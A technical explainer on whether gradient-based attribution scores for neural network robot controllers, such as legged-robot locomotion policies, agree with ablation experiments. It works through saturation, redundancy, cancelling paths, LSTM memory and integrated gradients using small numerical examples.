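# Checking gradient-based attributions for neural network controllers against ablation

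## What is being checked, and why a check is needed

A neural network controller, also called a policy, is a network that repeatedly turns sensor readings into motor commands while a machine runs. Gradient-based attribution is a family of calculations that score how much each sensor signal, or each number inside the network, contributes to a command. Ablation tests such a score by disabling the signal or number and measuring what changes. One backward pass through the network's arithmetic yields all the scores for a given command, while ablation needs a new computation, and often many complete runs of the machine, for each signal or number disabled. Because the scores take less computation, people compute them first and then have to find out how far they can trust them.

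### The controller and its loop

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a simulated four-legged robot. Every 20 milliseconds, the controller receives 176 numbers, called input signals. Thirty-three give the robot's speed in three directions, its rate of turning about three axes, its tilt, and the angles and speeds of its 12 joints. Three more give the forward, sideways and turning speeds commanded by the user. The other 140 are depth readings of the ground under the robot.

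The signals pass through two layers of hidden units, 512 in the first and 256 in the second. A hidden unit is one number that the network computes by multiplying its inputs by weights, adding the results and applying a simple nonlinear function to the sum. After a further layer with memory, the network outputs 12 motor torques, three for each leg.

The torques move the legs, which push against the ground and shift the body, and 20 milliseconds later the sensors pick up the new state. The controller's actions thus change what it senses next. This is called a closed loop, and it makes the effect of any interference hard to predict. When Rush and colleagues fixed the forward-speed signal at zero during a walk, the robot sped up. In their explanation, the network kept receiving a speed of zero while the true speed rose, so it kept driving the legs harder until the robot fell over. In a network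 that labels photographs, a false input affects only one answer.

A rollout is one complete run of the loop, from the starting pose to a fall or a time limit. In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used rollouts of up to 12 seconds, or 600 passes through the network at 50 commands a second.

Such a controller gets its weights from reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. For the four-legged robot, the reward depended on how closely the body followed the commanded velocity, with penalties for knee collisions, abrupt changes of torque and similar faults. Training ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and took just under 11 hours on one graphics card. A conventional controller computes the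 error between command and measurement explicitly, so an engineer can read the role of each signal from the formula. The reward used to train the neural network specifies how the robot should move, but not which signals the network should use or how.

The layer with memory is a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer with 128 cells. Each cell carries two numbers from one control step to the next. The cell state can hold information for a long time, while the hidden state serves as short-term memory and also feeds the output layer. A command can therefore depend on earlier steps as well as on the current readings. Other designs have no memory layer. For example, the robot hand in *Fingers as Legs* (2026), which crawls on its fingers, uses a feedforward network that receives a short history of its inputs and outputs small changes to the joints' target positions.

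A wiring diagram does not show how much each of these parts matters. Rush and colleagues held all the recurrent units (the numbers the LSTM carries forward) at their average values, and the robot still walked, though more slowly. Guan and colleagues reset the memory of a simulated humanoid's controller to zero before every step. Success fell from 19 of 21 test conditions to none, and every rollout ended within 1.3 seconds. The two results are only loosely comparable, because one group substituted averages and the other zeros. The humanoid's network also had a branch for processing depth input, but when Guan and colleagues replaced that input with other values at 252 recorded moments, the action did not change.

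### Sensitivity, contribution and need

The gradient of a motor command with respect to an input signal describes how the command responds to a tiny change in that signal when everything else stays fixed. It is the change in the command divided by the change in the signal, in the limit as the change in the signal shrinks to zero. Software computes it exactly by working backwards through the network's arithmetic.

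Suppose that at some instant the robot's roll angle, the sideways tilt of its body, is 0.02 radians, and the gradient of a hip torque with respect to that angle is 50 newton-metres per radian. Three questions about this example have different answers.

The gradient measures how sensitive the torque is to roll. It is 50 newton-metres per radian, and it would be the same if the robot were perfectly level.

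A simple estimate of how much roll contributed to this torque is the gradient multiplied by the roll value, which gives 1 newton-metre. If the robot were level, the estimate would be zero, because it compares the actual tilt with a tilt of zero. A different reference tilt would give a different contribution.

Neither number shows whether the robot needs the roll signal to walk. The joint angles and turning rates may carry much the same information, in which case the robot could walk without the roll signal. Or a small torque that the signal produces at the right moment may be all that keeps the robot upright. Only a rollout without the signal can distinguish these two cases.

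Confusing sensitivity with contribution is an easy and serious mistake. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions that meteorologists use as a test case. They compared plain gradients, which measure sensitivity, with the family of scores that weight the gradient by the signal's value to estimate contribution. The correlation was between −0.08 and 0.02 when signs were included, and at most 0.35 when only magnitudes were compared. On that evidence, a plain gradient is close to unrelated to a signal's contribution.

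Need differs from both because of the loop. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied a vision-language-action model, a large robot controller that takes camera images and written instructions and outputs movements. Over 30 simulated manipulation tasks, they re-ran the robot with chosen inputs replaced and recorded whether it still finished. This was a more faithful way to identify the inputs that success depended on than measuring the immediate change in the action. In some cases, later inputs made up for the loss of earlier ones and the robot still finished the task, although its path did not return to the original.

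Whether a controller needs a signal also depends on the behaviour, so a claim of need has to specify one. When Rush and colleagues disabled the four-legged robot's roll-rate signal, it walked with no visible change, but the same signal mattered a great deal when they pushed the robot sideways.

### Why nobody can check a score by looking at it

There is no list of true contributions to compare the scores with, although every weight in a trained network can be inspected. Hundreds of units that mix all 176 signals produce each torque, so dividing it among the signals requires a rule, and different rules give different results. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that one prediction can have many competing and contradictory explanations. Even with the exact equations of their system, Higgs and colleagues had to build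 a separate reference for each family of methods.

An attribution can look plausible and still be wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer in the world from the features that influence the model. An attribution is supposed to describe the features that influence the model. An engineer who accepts a high score for roll during a stumble because roll matters for balance has only considered the world. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that image networks may rely on shortcuts far from human intuition, so a score that looks odd can be correct. Good performance doesn't make plausibility a reliable test either. In the Lorenz experiment, the network's scores could depart furthest from the physics where its forecasts were best.

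Researchers can build artificial tasks in which the important features are known by design. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did so for images, tables and time series, tested nine widely used explanation methods, and found significant limitations. Such tests help in choosing a method, but they cannot show whether the scores it produces on a particular robot are correct.

Researchers often skipped this check. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed the use of saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its score, in reinforcement learning papers. It found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on such maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen also tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The claim is that the agent learns to open a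 tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. The map did light up around the tunnel, but when they mirrored the brick pattern, the bright region did not move with it. The claim therefore fails as a general account of what the agent had learned.

### Ablation, from pigeons to networks

Atrey and colleagues got their answer by changing something and observing the result. Ablation does this to a single part by replacing a signal or unit with a value that carries no current information and measuring the effect.

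Ablation comes from experiments on animals. In the early nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed a pigeon's cerebellum slice by slice. According to a notice in *Medical and Physical Intelligence*, the first slice caused only slight weakness and hesitation. When he reached the middle layers, the bird walked like a drunken person. After further cuts it could not walk at all, though it still saw and heard very well. By 1831 Flourens's *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System* had appeared in English.

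Objections to ablation came quickly and are still good ones. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* recounts that Gall, an anatomist, asked how anyone could remove one part of a brain without affecting its neighbours. He also denied that losing a function after damage shows that the damaged part alone was responsible for it. Later in the nineteenth century, David Ferrier made a famous mistake using the method. He damaged a region in the parietal lobe of monkeys, saw them stare blankly and run into objects, and concluded that he had found the primary visual cortex. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* explains that it lies in the occipital lobe, where his rival Hermann Munk had placed it.

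An artificial network removes Gall's first worry, because the experimenter can overwrite exactly one number, leave the rest untouched, and repeat the run from the same starting state. His second worry still applies, because an ablation can establish that a behaviour needs a part without showing what the part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, researchers disabled the transistors of a chip one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of several video games. Some transistors were essential for one game only. Calling one of them the Donkey Kong transistor would be wrong, since these transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and have no special tie to any game.

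Researchers have lesioned walking controllers since the late 1980s. In *Heterogeneous Neural Networks for Adaptive Behavior in Dynamic Environments*, Chiel, Beer and Sterling designed a network by hand for a simulated six-legged insect, then removed the sensors that detect when a leg has swung fully forward. The orderly back-to-front wave of steps broke down completely at low speed, but the gait hardly changed at high speed.

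In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) ablated a trained network that guided a metal loop along a bent wire. They divided one layer into ten groups of neurons, zeroed each group in turn and compared the resulting actions with the originals. Only a few groups made a large difference when zeroed, and no single removal destroyed the network's ability to produce a given movement. This resilience makes any ablation harder to interpret, because a part can contribute to the network's behavior even if removing it changes little.

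In most machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" removes a component of the design to show that it was worth including. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) contrasts this with the neuroscientist's sense, in which researchers disable parts of a trained network to learn what those parts contribute. Checking an attribution requires the second kind of ablation, with the trained weights unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats animal lesions and network ablations as the same type of intervention, and lists several common replacements for the ablated values: zeros, averages, added noise, and values taken from another input.

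### Who relies on the answer

A sensor costs money and can break, so engineers choosing sensors want to know whether the robot could work without it. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) ranked a four-legged robot's signals by a saliency analysis and then trained new gaits on only the top-ranked ones.

Someone diagnosing a failure usually wants to know what contributed to it at one moment in one rollout, such as which signal or internal unit produced the command that tipped the robot over. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) looks for such explanations inside the network.

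Before a controller goes into service, people have to judge whether it relies on the right information. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses attribution to assess whether a controller for an industrial compressed-air system had learned physically plausible responses to its inputs. Reviewers hope to find plausible responses, so a wrong attribution score can easily mislead them. If the controller relies on the wrong signal but the attribution gives a high score to the right one, they will approve the controller.

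## Computing the gradient scores

Computing a gradient score involves choosing one output number, running the network, working backwards through it to get the gradients, multiplying each gradient by its signal's value, and combining the results over time steps, motors and groups of signals. Running the network, getting the gradients and multiplying them takes only a few lines of code. Choosing the output and how to combine the results takes more thought, because these choices can reverse a ranking.

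Gradient scores can be worked out by hand for a small controller that receives two signals, the robot's sideways speed $v$ and its roll angle $r$, and outputs one motor command, $\tanh(2v + r)$. The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so the command stays between those values. At the moment being explained, $v = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, so the command is $\tanh(1.2) \approx 0.834$.

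### Choosing the target

Computing gradient scores requires choosing a single number to differentiate, called the target. A robot with 12 motors produces 12 candidates every 20 milliseconds, so the analyst has to pick a motor and a moment. Rush and colleagues picked the torque at the right hind hip during recovery from a sideways push, because they had already seen the robot avoid falling by swinging that leg outwards. Scores for that torque are evidence about the leg swing and may not hold for a knee, or for the same hip in ordinary walking.

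Summing several motor outputs into one target is quick, but it only makes sense if the sum is meaningful. For the compressed-air controller, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* computed one set of contributions for the sum of all the compressors' settings, which is reasonable for machines that fill the same tank. On a legged robot, a signal that raises the left hip torque by 5 and lowers the right one by 5 would score zero because the two changes cancel in the sum.

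If the network ends in a function like tanh, the target can be the final command or the number that goes into the function. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, used the number before the function, because a signal's score for the final output shrinks when other signals have already pushed that output close to its ceiling. In the two-signal controller, the number before the function is $2v + r$, and the signals contribute 1.0 and 0.2 to it. The choice of target cannot change the ranking at a single moment, because the last function scales every score by the same factor, but that factor varies over time, so a ranking averaged over a rollout can change. The final command is the better target if the scores will be compared with measured changes in the command.

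### Running the network and working backwards

The forward pass uses the signals recorded at one moment in a rollout and the memory the controller held at that moment. With the wrong memory, an LSTM can turn the same sensor readings into a different command, and the gradients are then computed for that command instead of the recorded one. Comparing the recomputed command with the recorded one catches this mistake.

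The backward pass applies the chain rule. It starts at the target with a derivative of 1 and moves towards the inputs, multiplying by each weight and by the slope of each nonlinear function on the way, and adding the results where several routes meet. For the two-signal controller, the slope of tanh at 1.2 is $1 - 0.834^2$, or 0.305. Multiplying by the weights 2 and 1 gives gradients of 0.610 for speed and 0.305 for roll. Written for a target $F$ and a signal $x_i$, the plain gradient is

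$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Rush and colleagues used PyTorch, setting the `requires_grad` flag on the values they wanted to score and then calling `backward()` on the chosen torque. The flagged values can be sensor signals or numbers inside the network, so the same procedure also scores hidden units.

Each target needs its own backward pass. Scoring all 12 motors at every step of a 12-second rollout takes 7,200 backward passes, far fewer than the 105,600 forward passes needed to zero each of 176 signals at each step.

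The plain gradient depends on the units. If the speed sensor reports centimetres per second instead of metres per second, the speed gradient falls from 0.610 to 0.0061 and roll, at 0.305, moves into first place, even though the controller has not changed. For this reason, people usually compare gradients on normalised signals, rescaled to a common range or spread. The compressed-air study did this, and it cautions that the scores rank the signals but cannot be read as physical quantities.

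### Multiplying by the signal's value

Gradient-times-input is

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the two-signal controller, multiplying each input by its gradient gives $0.5 \times 0.610 = 0.305$ for speed and $0.2 \times 0.305 = 0.061$ for roll. Speed has twice the gradient of roll but five times the score. Multiplying by the input can also reverse the ranking of two inputs. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a fund whose final capital is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has the larger gradient, but if the first is $100,000 and the second is $1,000, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000.

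Gradient-times-input is also an estimate of what an ablation would show. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it is a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends a function from a known point along a straight line. Starting from the actual input and moving signal $i$ to zero, the approximation is

$$F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \approx F(x) + (0 - x_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Rearranging gives

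$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \approx x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

The left side is the change in the command from zeroing the signal for one pass and leaving everything else alone. The right side is the score. The score therefore predicts the result of that particular experiment, in which the robot has no time to react.

The approximation drops terms that grow at least as fast as the square of the signal's distance from zero, so it tends to be more accurate for small signals. Zeroing roll moves it by 0.2 and changes the command by 0.072, close to the 0.061 its score predicts. Zeroing speed moves it by 0.5 and changes the command by 0.636, but its score predicts only 0.305. The score for speed is too low because tanh has already started to level off at 1.2, an early case of saturation. The estimate can still work well in networks larger than this one. In one test on a small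 tanh network that classified handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-times-input came closer than the other gradient methods to the effect of zeroing single pixels.

Rescaling a signal no longer changes its score, since it multiplies the value and divides the gradient by the same amount, but shifting the signal still does. Many controllers subtract each signal's average before using it, so zero then stands for the average. Suppose the average sideways speed is 0.45 and the average roll is zero. The score for speed becomes $0.610 \times 0.05$, or 0.031, and roll ranks first with 0.061. Each ranking is correct for its own reference values, and an ablation used to check a ranking has to substitute those same values.

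### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for slopes that are flat at the actual input. The method takes a baseline input $x'$, moves all the signals together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

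Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. With a baseline of zero, the two-signal controller's average slope is $\tanh(1.2)/1.2$, or 0.695, and the scores are 0.695 for speed and 0.139 for roll.

When the integral is computed exactly, the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, here 0.834. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call this completeness. This property can be used to check the calculation, because software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. With five points, the example's scores add up to 0.748, about 10 percent short. With 20, they reach 0.813. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5 percent, but needed 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system. If the total is too far off, the sum needs more points. A correct total shows only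 that the sum is accurate, not that the baseline was sensible.

| | Calculation | Speed | Roll | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | slope at the input | 0.610 | 0.305 | – |
| Gradient-times-input | value × slope at the input | 0.305 | 0.061 | 0.366 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | value × average slope as both signals grow from zero | 0.695 | 0.139 | 0.834 |
| Zeroing one signal | value × average slope as that signal alone grows from zero | 0.636 | 0.072 | 0.708 |

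The last row uses a result from Ancona and colleagues, who show that the effect of zeroing a signal equals the signal's value times an average slope. Integrated gradients has the same form but averages the slope along a different path. It comes closer to the measured effect for speed, while gradient-times-input comes closer for roll, which integrated gradients overstates by almost a factor of two. All the methods in the table rank the signals in the same order, but the ratio of speed's score to roll's ranges from 2 to 1 for the plain gradient to nearly 9 to 1 for zeroing.

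A correct attribution can also disagree with a correct ablation. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients from zero gives the first input all the credit. But zeroing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ablation finds them equally important. Another rule in their paper switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the possible orders. This gives each input half the credit. They regard the choice between these two attributions as somewhat subjective.

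### When relevance propagation gives the same answer

Rush and colleagues describe gradient-times-input as the method of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older way of dividing up an output. The two are the same only for some networks. LRP starts with the output's value and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

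$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{\sum_k w_{jk}x_k + b_j + \epsilon_j}\,R_j.$$

In this formula $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant that unit $j$ adds to its sum (its bias), and $\epsilon_j$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Ancona and colleagues proved that this rule amounts to gradient-times-input with one substitution. Wherever the chain rule uses the slope of a nonlinear function $f$ at its input $z$, LRP uses the ratio $f(z)/z$. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its ratio and its slope are both 1 for positive inputs and both 0 for negative ones, so the two methods coincide if

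- every nonlinear function between the signals and the target is a ReLU,
- the bias is included in the denominator,
- $\epsilon_j$ is small enough to ignore, and
- the network never multiplies two computed numbers together.

A tanh breaks the first condition. At 1.2 its slope is 0.305 and its ratio of output to input is 0.695, so LRP gives the two-signal controller scores of 0.695 and 0.139, the same as integrated gradients. This match depends on the controller having a single nonlinear unit and no bias. In deeper networks the two methods generally give different scores, because average slopes do not multiply along a path as ordinary slopes do. The sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, causes more trouble. It outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, so its ratio becomes enormous near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated the scores on a few inputs and produced nothing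 meaningful.

LRP has another weakness as a predictor of ablation effects. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that give identical outputs for every input, yet LRP scores their inputs differently. Zeroing an input has the same effect in both networks, so LRP must be wrong about that effect for at least one of them. Gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function a network computes.

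LSTMs break both the first condition and the last. Their gates are sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1 that the network multiplies by other signals to control how much of each passes through. If a gate is 0.5 and the signal is 0.8, their product is 0.4, but gradient-times-input assigns 0.4 to the gate and another 0.4 to the signal, which adds up to twice the output. *MambaLRP* (2024) identifies this doubling in a newer kind of gated network and removes it by treating half of the product as a constant.

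Whether the doubling is an error depends on how the scores are used. Both scores are exactly right for predicting what happens when one factor is ablated alone, since zeroing either factor removes the whole 0.4. They are wrong as shares of a total. They also mislead when one sensor signal feeds both factors, because the scores for its two routes add up to 0.8, but zeroing the sensor removes only 0.4 if both factors are proportional to the signal.

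Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, support a different LRP rule, which assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, because they see a gate as controlling the flow of information without being information itself. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested that rule on LSTMs with a single memory cell that had learned to add two numbers hidden in a sequence. Both the rule and gradient-times-input recovered the two numbers perfectly. But addition is a linear task, so this result is weak evidence about a controller working near its limits. Giving gates no credit is also risky for a controller, because if roll acts mainly by opening a gate, it will score close to zero even though the robot may fall without it.

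### What memory adds

When a controller has memory, the analyst can choose where to stop the backward pass. Stopping at the current step treats the stored memory as one more set of inputs. Rush and colleagues did this, scoring both the sensor signals and the 256 numbers that their LSTM carries forward. These scores can show that memory contributed to a torque, but not which earlier sensor readings the information came from.

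Backpropagation through time traces the torque back to those earlier readings. The software copies the network once for each past step, connects the copies through the memory, and applies the chain rule to the whole. Each signal then has a separate score for each step, so 176 signals over 16 steps (320 milliseconds) give 2,816 scores for one torque.

The memory cell determines how much of the gradient survives the trip. An LSTM updates its cell state $c$ by

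$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is new content, $i_t$ is a gate that admits it, and $f_t$ is the forget gate, which sets how much of the old state to keep. Along this direct route, each step back multiplies the gradient by a forget gate. After 16 steps at 0.99, 85 percent of the gradient remains. At 0.9 it is 19 percent, and at 0.5 almost nothing.

A small score for an old reading is therefore often correct, since the forget gate erases the information along with the gradient, but it can also be wrong. According to *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), this repeated multiplication biases the scores towards recent inputs. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiment with artificial data in which the informative features appeared early, midway or late. In an ordinary LSTM,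 gradient scores identified the late features best, but after a modified training procedure the position no longer mattered.

The number of steps the attribution goes back can be chosen separately from the number used in training. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) compared walking controllers trained with gradients that went back 4 steps and 16 steps. The 16-step controller withstood pushes better, possibly because it could keep track of the body's acceleration for longer. An attribution that stops after 4 steps would miss any older information such a controller uses. It is safer to increase the number of steps until the scores stop changing.

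Even with the longest window, the gradient only measures influence that passes through the network. An earlier roll reading also affects the present command through the robot's body, since it changes how the robot moves and therefore what the sensors read later. Ordinary backpropagation misses this effect because it treats the recorded readings as fixed. A full rollout with the roll signal disabled includes the effect.

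### Combining the scores

Scores from a single moment are rarely conclusive, so most people combine scores over time and have to decide whether to keep the signs. Suppose the two-signal robot sways, and a little later $v = -0.3$ while $r$ is still 0.2. Gradient-times-input is now −0.513 for speed and 0.171 for roll. Adding the signed scores from the two moments gives −0.208 for speed and 0.232 for roll, so roll ranks higher. Adding the absolute values instead gives 0.818 for speed and 0.232 for roll, which puts speed well ahead.

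Signed sums suit questions about direction, such as whether a signal pushed the leg outwards over the whole recovery. If a signal swings back and forth with every stride, its positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so absolute values better measure how active it was. Squaring the scores gives more weight to extreme moments than taking absolute values does. Sums and means over time give the same ranking if every signal has the same number of time steps.

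Summing and averaging the scores can rank groups of signals differently. Rush and colleagues' robot has 140 depth readings and one roll signal. If each depth reading scores 0.01 and roll scores 0.5, depth ranks higher by sum (1.4 to 0.5) but lower by mean (0.01 to 0.5). The signed sum is the right total to compare with a group ablation because, by the same Taylor approximation as before, it estimates the effect of zeroing the whole group at once. A sum of absolute values does not estimate the result of any ablation.

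The scores also depend on which states are included. The compressed-air study averaged absolute gradients over 800 randomly generated states. Random states cover unusual conditions, but for a walking robot many would combine joint angles and speeds that never occur together. Rush and colleagues used recorded walking instead. They plotted the sensor scores over time, and for internal units they looked at how far each score departed from its values in an undisturbed gait. By that measure, a unit that contributes heavily to every step ranks low if the push doesn't affect it.

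Several of these choices often change at once, which makes disagreements hard to trace. The compressed-air study also used SHAP, a method from game theory that divides an output among its inputs relative to a set of reference states. For three compressors and a three-step demand forecast, the first forecast value ranked above every compressor's current level by gradient, but below one compressor's level by SHAP. The gradients measured sensitivity, while SHAP measured contribution and used a different sample of 120 states, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

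### Robot arms, with negative inputs and outputs

Methods designed for image classifiers often assume positive inputs and outputs, but joint angles and torques are centred on zero, so about half of them may be negative at any time. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) adapts relevance propagation to controllers that move an arm using a camera image and joint readings.

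The first problem was that relevance could cancel out. If a hidden unit contributes 4 to one motor's torque and −4 to another's, its combined relevance is zero, although it helped drive both. Kim and Choi flipped the sign of each negative torque and of the weights leading to it before passing relevance back. They did the same for negative inputs. Relevance then goes only to the inputs that pushed a torque in the direction it took, and all of it is positive. As a result, the scores no longer show when a signal opposed a movement.

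Kim and Choi also had to combine the scores for motors of unequal importance, since the same torque moves the hand further at some joints than at others. They used a model of the arm to apply each torque separately, measured how far the hand moved per unit of torque, and weighted that motor's scores accordingly. When they had no such model, they gave every motor a weight of 1. The weighted scores relate to the movement of the hand, so the signals' ranking can differ from their ranking for any single torque.

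Averaged over a run, the image received about 20 percent of the relevance in a simulated reaching task, 60 percent in inserting a peg, 30 percent in opening a door and 35 percent in reaching with a real arm. Its share was high at the start of a movement and then fell, while the share of the joint positions rose. To check these results, Kim and Choi compared three attribution methods and found similar trends. This agreement is fairly weak support because all three methods pass scores backwards through the same network and could share an error.

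When the target was moved partway through a reach, the joint positions' share dropped suddenly and recovered several steps later, while the shares of the image and joint speeds rose. Since the shares add up to 100 percent, the joint positions' share could have dropped even if they contributed just as much to the torques. Plotting the unnormalised scores next to the shares would show whether the joint positions' contribution also fell.

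## How gradient scores go wrong

Even a correctly computed gradient score can rank the signals wrongly, for several reasons. Most of these problems produce signs that an analyst can look for before running a full set of ablations. Integrated gradients fixes some of them but not others, and it introduces a few errors of its own.

### Saturation

The two-signal controller outputs $\tanh(2v + r)$, which levels off at 1. Suppose a hard push raises the sideways speed $v$ to 2 while the roll angle $r$ is 0.2. The input to tanh is then 4.2, the command is 0.9996, and the slope of tanh is only 0.0009. Gradient-times-input gives speed a score of about 0.004, but zeroing speed changes the command by 0.80, some 200 times as much. The gradient is correct for small changes in speed, which would hardly alter the command, but it is a poor guide to a change as large as removing the signal.

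Adding up the scores reveals saturation. The scores for speed and roll total less than 0.004, although the command is almost 1 and would be 0 if both signals were 0. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* reports the same gap in a large image network. The network gave the label "fireboat" a score of 0.999961, but the gradient-times-input scores of all the pixels added up to 0.000046. As the researchers dimmed the picture, the output stayed flat until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original.

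A walking robot's motor commands are most likely to saturate in emergencies. Control software usually clips any command that exceeds the motor's maximum torque. Ordinary steps seldom need that much torque, but a robot catching itself after a push may need it from several motors at once. Beyond the limit, the clipped command's gradient is exactly zero, so every input signal scores zero at the moments an engineer most wants to explain. A second-order correction does not help, because the curvature is also zero. Averaging the scores over the whole rollout hides the problem, because the saturated steps add almost nothing and the ranking mostly describes calm walking. It therefore helps to count the steps at which each command is at its limit.

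If the clipping comes after the network's last layer, the analyst can score the unclipped command instead, as long as any ablation used to check the scores also measures changes in the unclipped command.

Integrated gradients restores the missing credit. With a baseline of zero, speed scores 0.952 and roll 0.048, which add up to the command. The scores still differ from the ablation results, especially for roll, since zeroing it alone changes the command by only 0.0002. Roll's score accumulates early on the path, where both signals are small and tanh is still steep.

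Saturation matters more in some networks than in others. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used attribution scores to choose which pixels to erase so that a network would mistake one handwritten digit for another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient-times-input, which suggests that saturation was uncommon in that network. The same paper proposes DeepLIFT, which replaces the slope at each nonlinear function with the average slope between a reference input and the actual one. DeepLIFT handles flat regions in a single backward pass. But Ancona and colleagues found that it gave no meaningful results on recurrent networks with gates, such as LSTMs, so integrated gradients is the safer choice for a controller with an LSTM.

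### Redundant signals

Suppose a command is $\min(1, a + b)$ and both signals, $a$ and $b$, are 1. Their sum is 2, so the command is capped at 1 and both gradients are zero. Zeroing either signal alone leaves a sum of 1, so the command stays at 1. It drops to 0 only when both signals are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network like this to show that gradients and single ablations can both fail on the same input.

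This failure is dangerous for anyone who checks scores against ablations, because the two methods agree. It could happen on a legged robot if the joint sensors and the gyroscope both register a stumble and either one is enough to trigger the full corrective torque. Both methods would then rate each signal as unimportant, and an engineer might conclude that the robot can do without both.

Redundancy shows up when removing a group of signals together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Testing every pair of 176 signals would take 15,400 ablations, so it makes sense to start with groups of sensors that measure the same motion.

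Integrated gradients corrects the scores. As $a$ and $b$ increase together from zero, the command rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so each signal scores 0.5 and the total is correct. Removing either signal alone still has no effect, so ablation now disagrees with integrated gradients. An analyst should remove both signals at once before concluding that the attribution is wrong.

### Paths that cancel

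The backward pass adds up the slopes of all the routes from a signal to a command. If one route pushes the command up and another pushes it down, the sum can be close to zero at the current reading even though the signal matters.

A gradient score can be zero for a signal that affects the output. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two signals, $p$ and $q$, as $p - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$. When $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, the direct route from $p$ has a slope of 1 and the route through the ReLU has a slope of −1, so the gradient for $p$ is zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline has the same problem, because $p$ stays larger than $q$ along the path and the two routes keep canceling. It gives $q$ all the credit, although zeroing either signal lowers the output from 1 to 0.

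Shrikumar and colleagues saw a similar error in a network they trained to detect whether two short patterns were both present in artificial DNA sequences. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients occasionally gave one pattern a score of zero or less in sequences that contained both. A version of DeepLIFT that tracks positive and negative contributions separately corrected these cases. For the smaller-of-two function, this version gives each signal half the credit.

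The scores of the hidden units, which the same backward pass can provide, show cancellation. In the example, $p$ scores zero but the ReLU unit it feeds scores −2. An input signal that scores close to zero but feeds units with large scores is worth ablating. Sometimes the ablation will confirm that the controller ignores the signal, because the routes may cancel at every value of the signal.

### Noisy gradients

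A function can be smooth enough for control even if its slope varies widely. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so a motor following it would barely show the ripple. But its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Near $x = 0.5$, gradient-times-input ranges from about −4.5 to 5.5, depending on the exact value of $x$.

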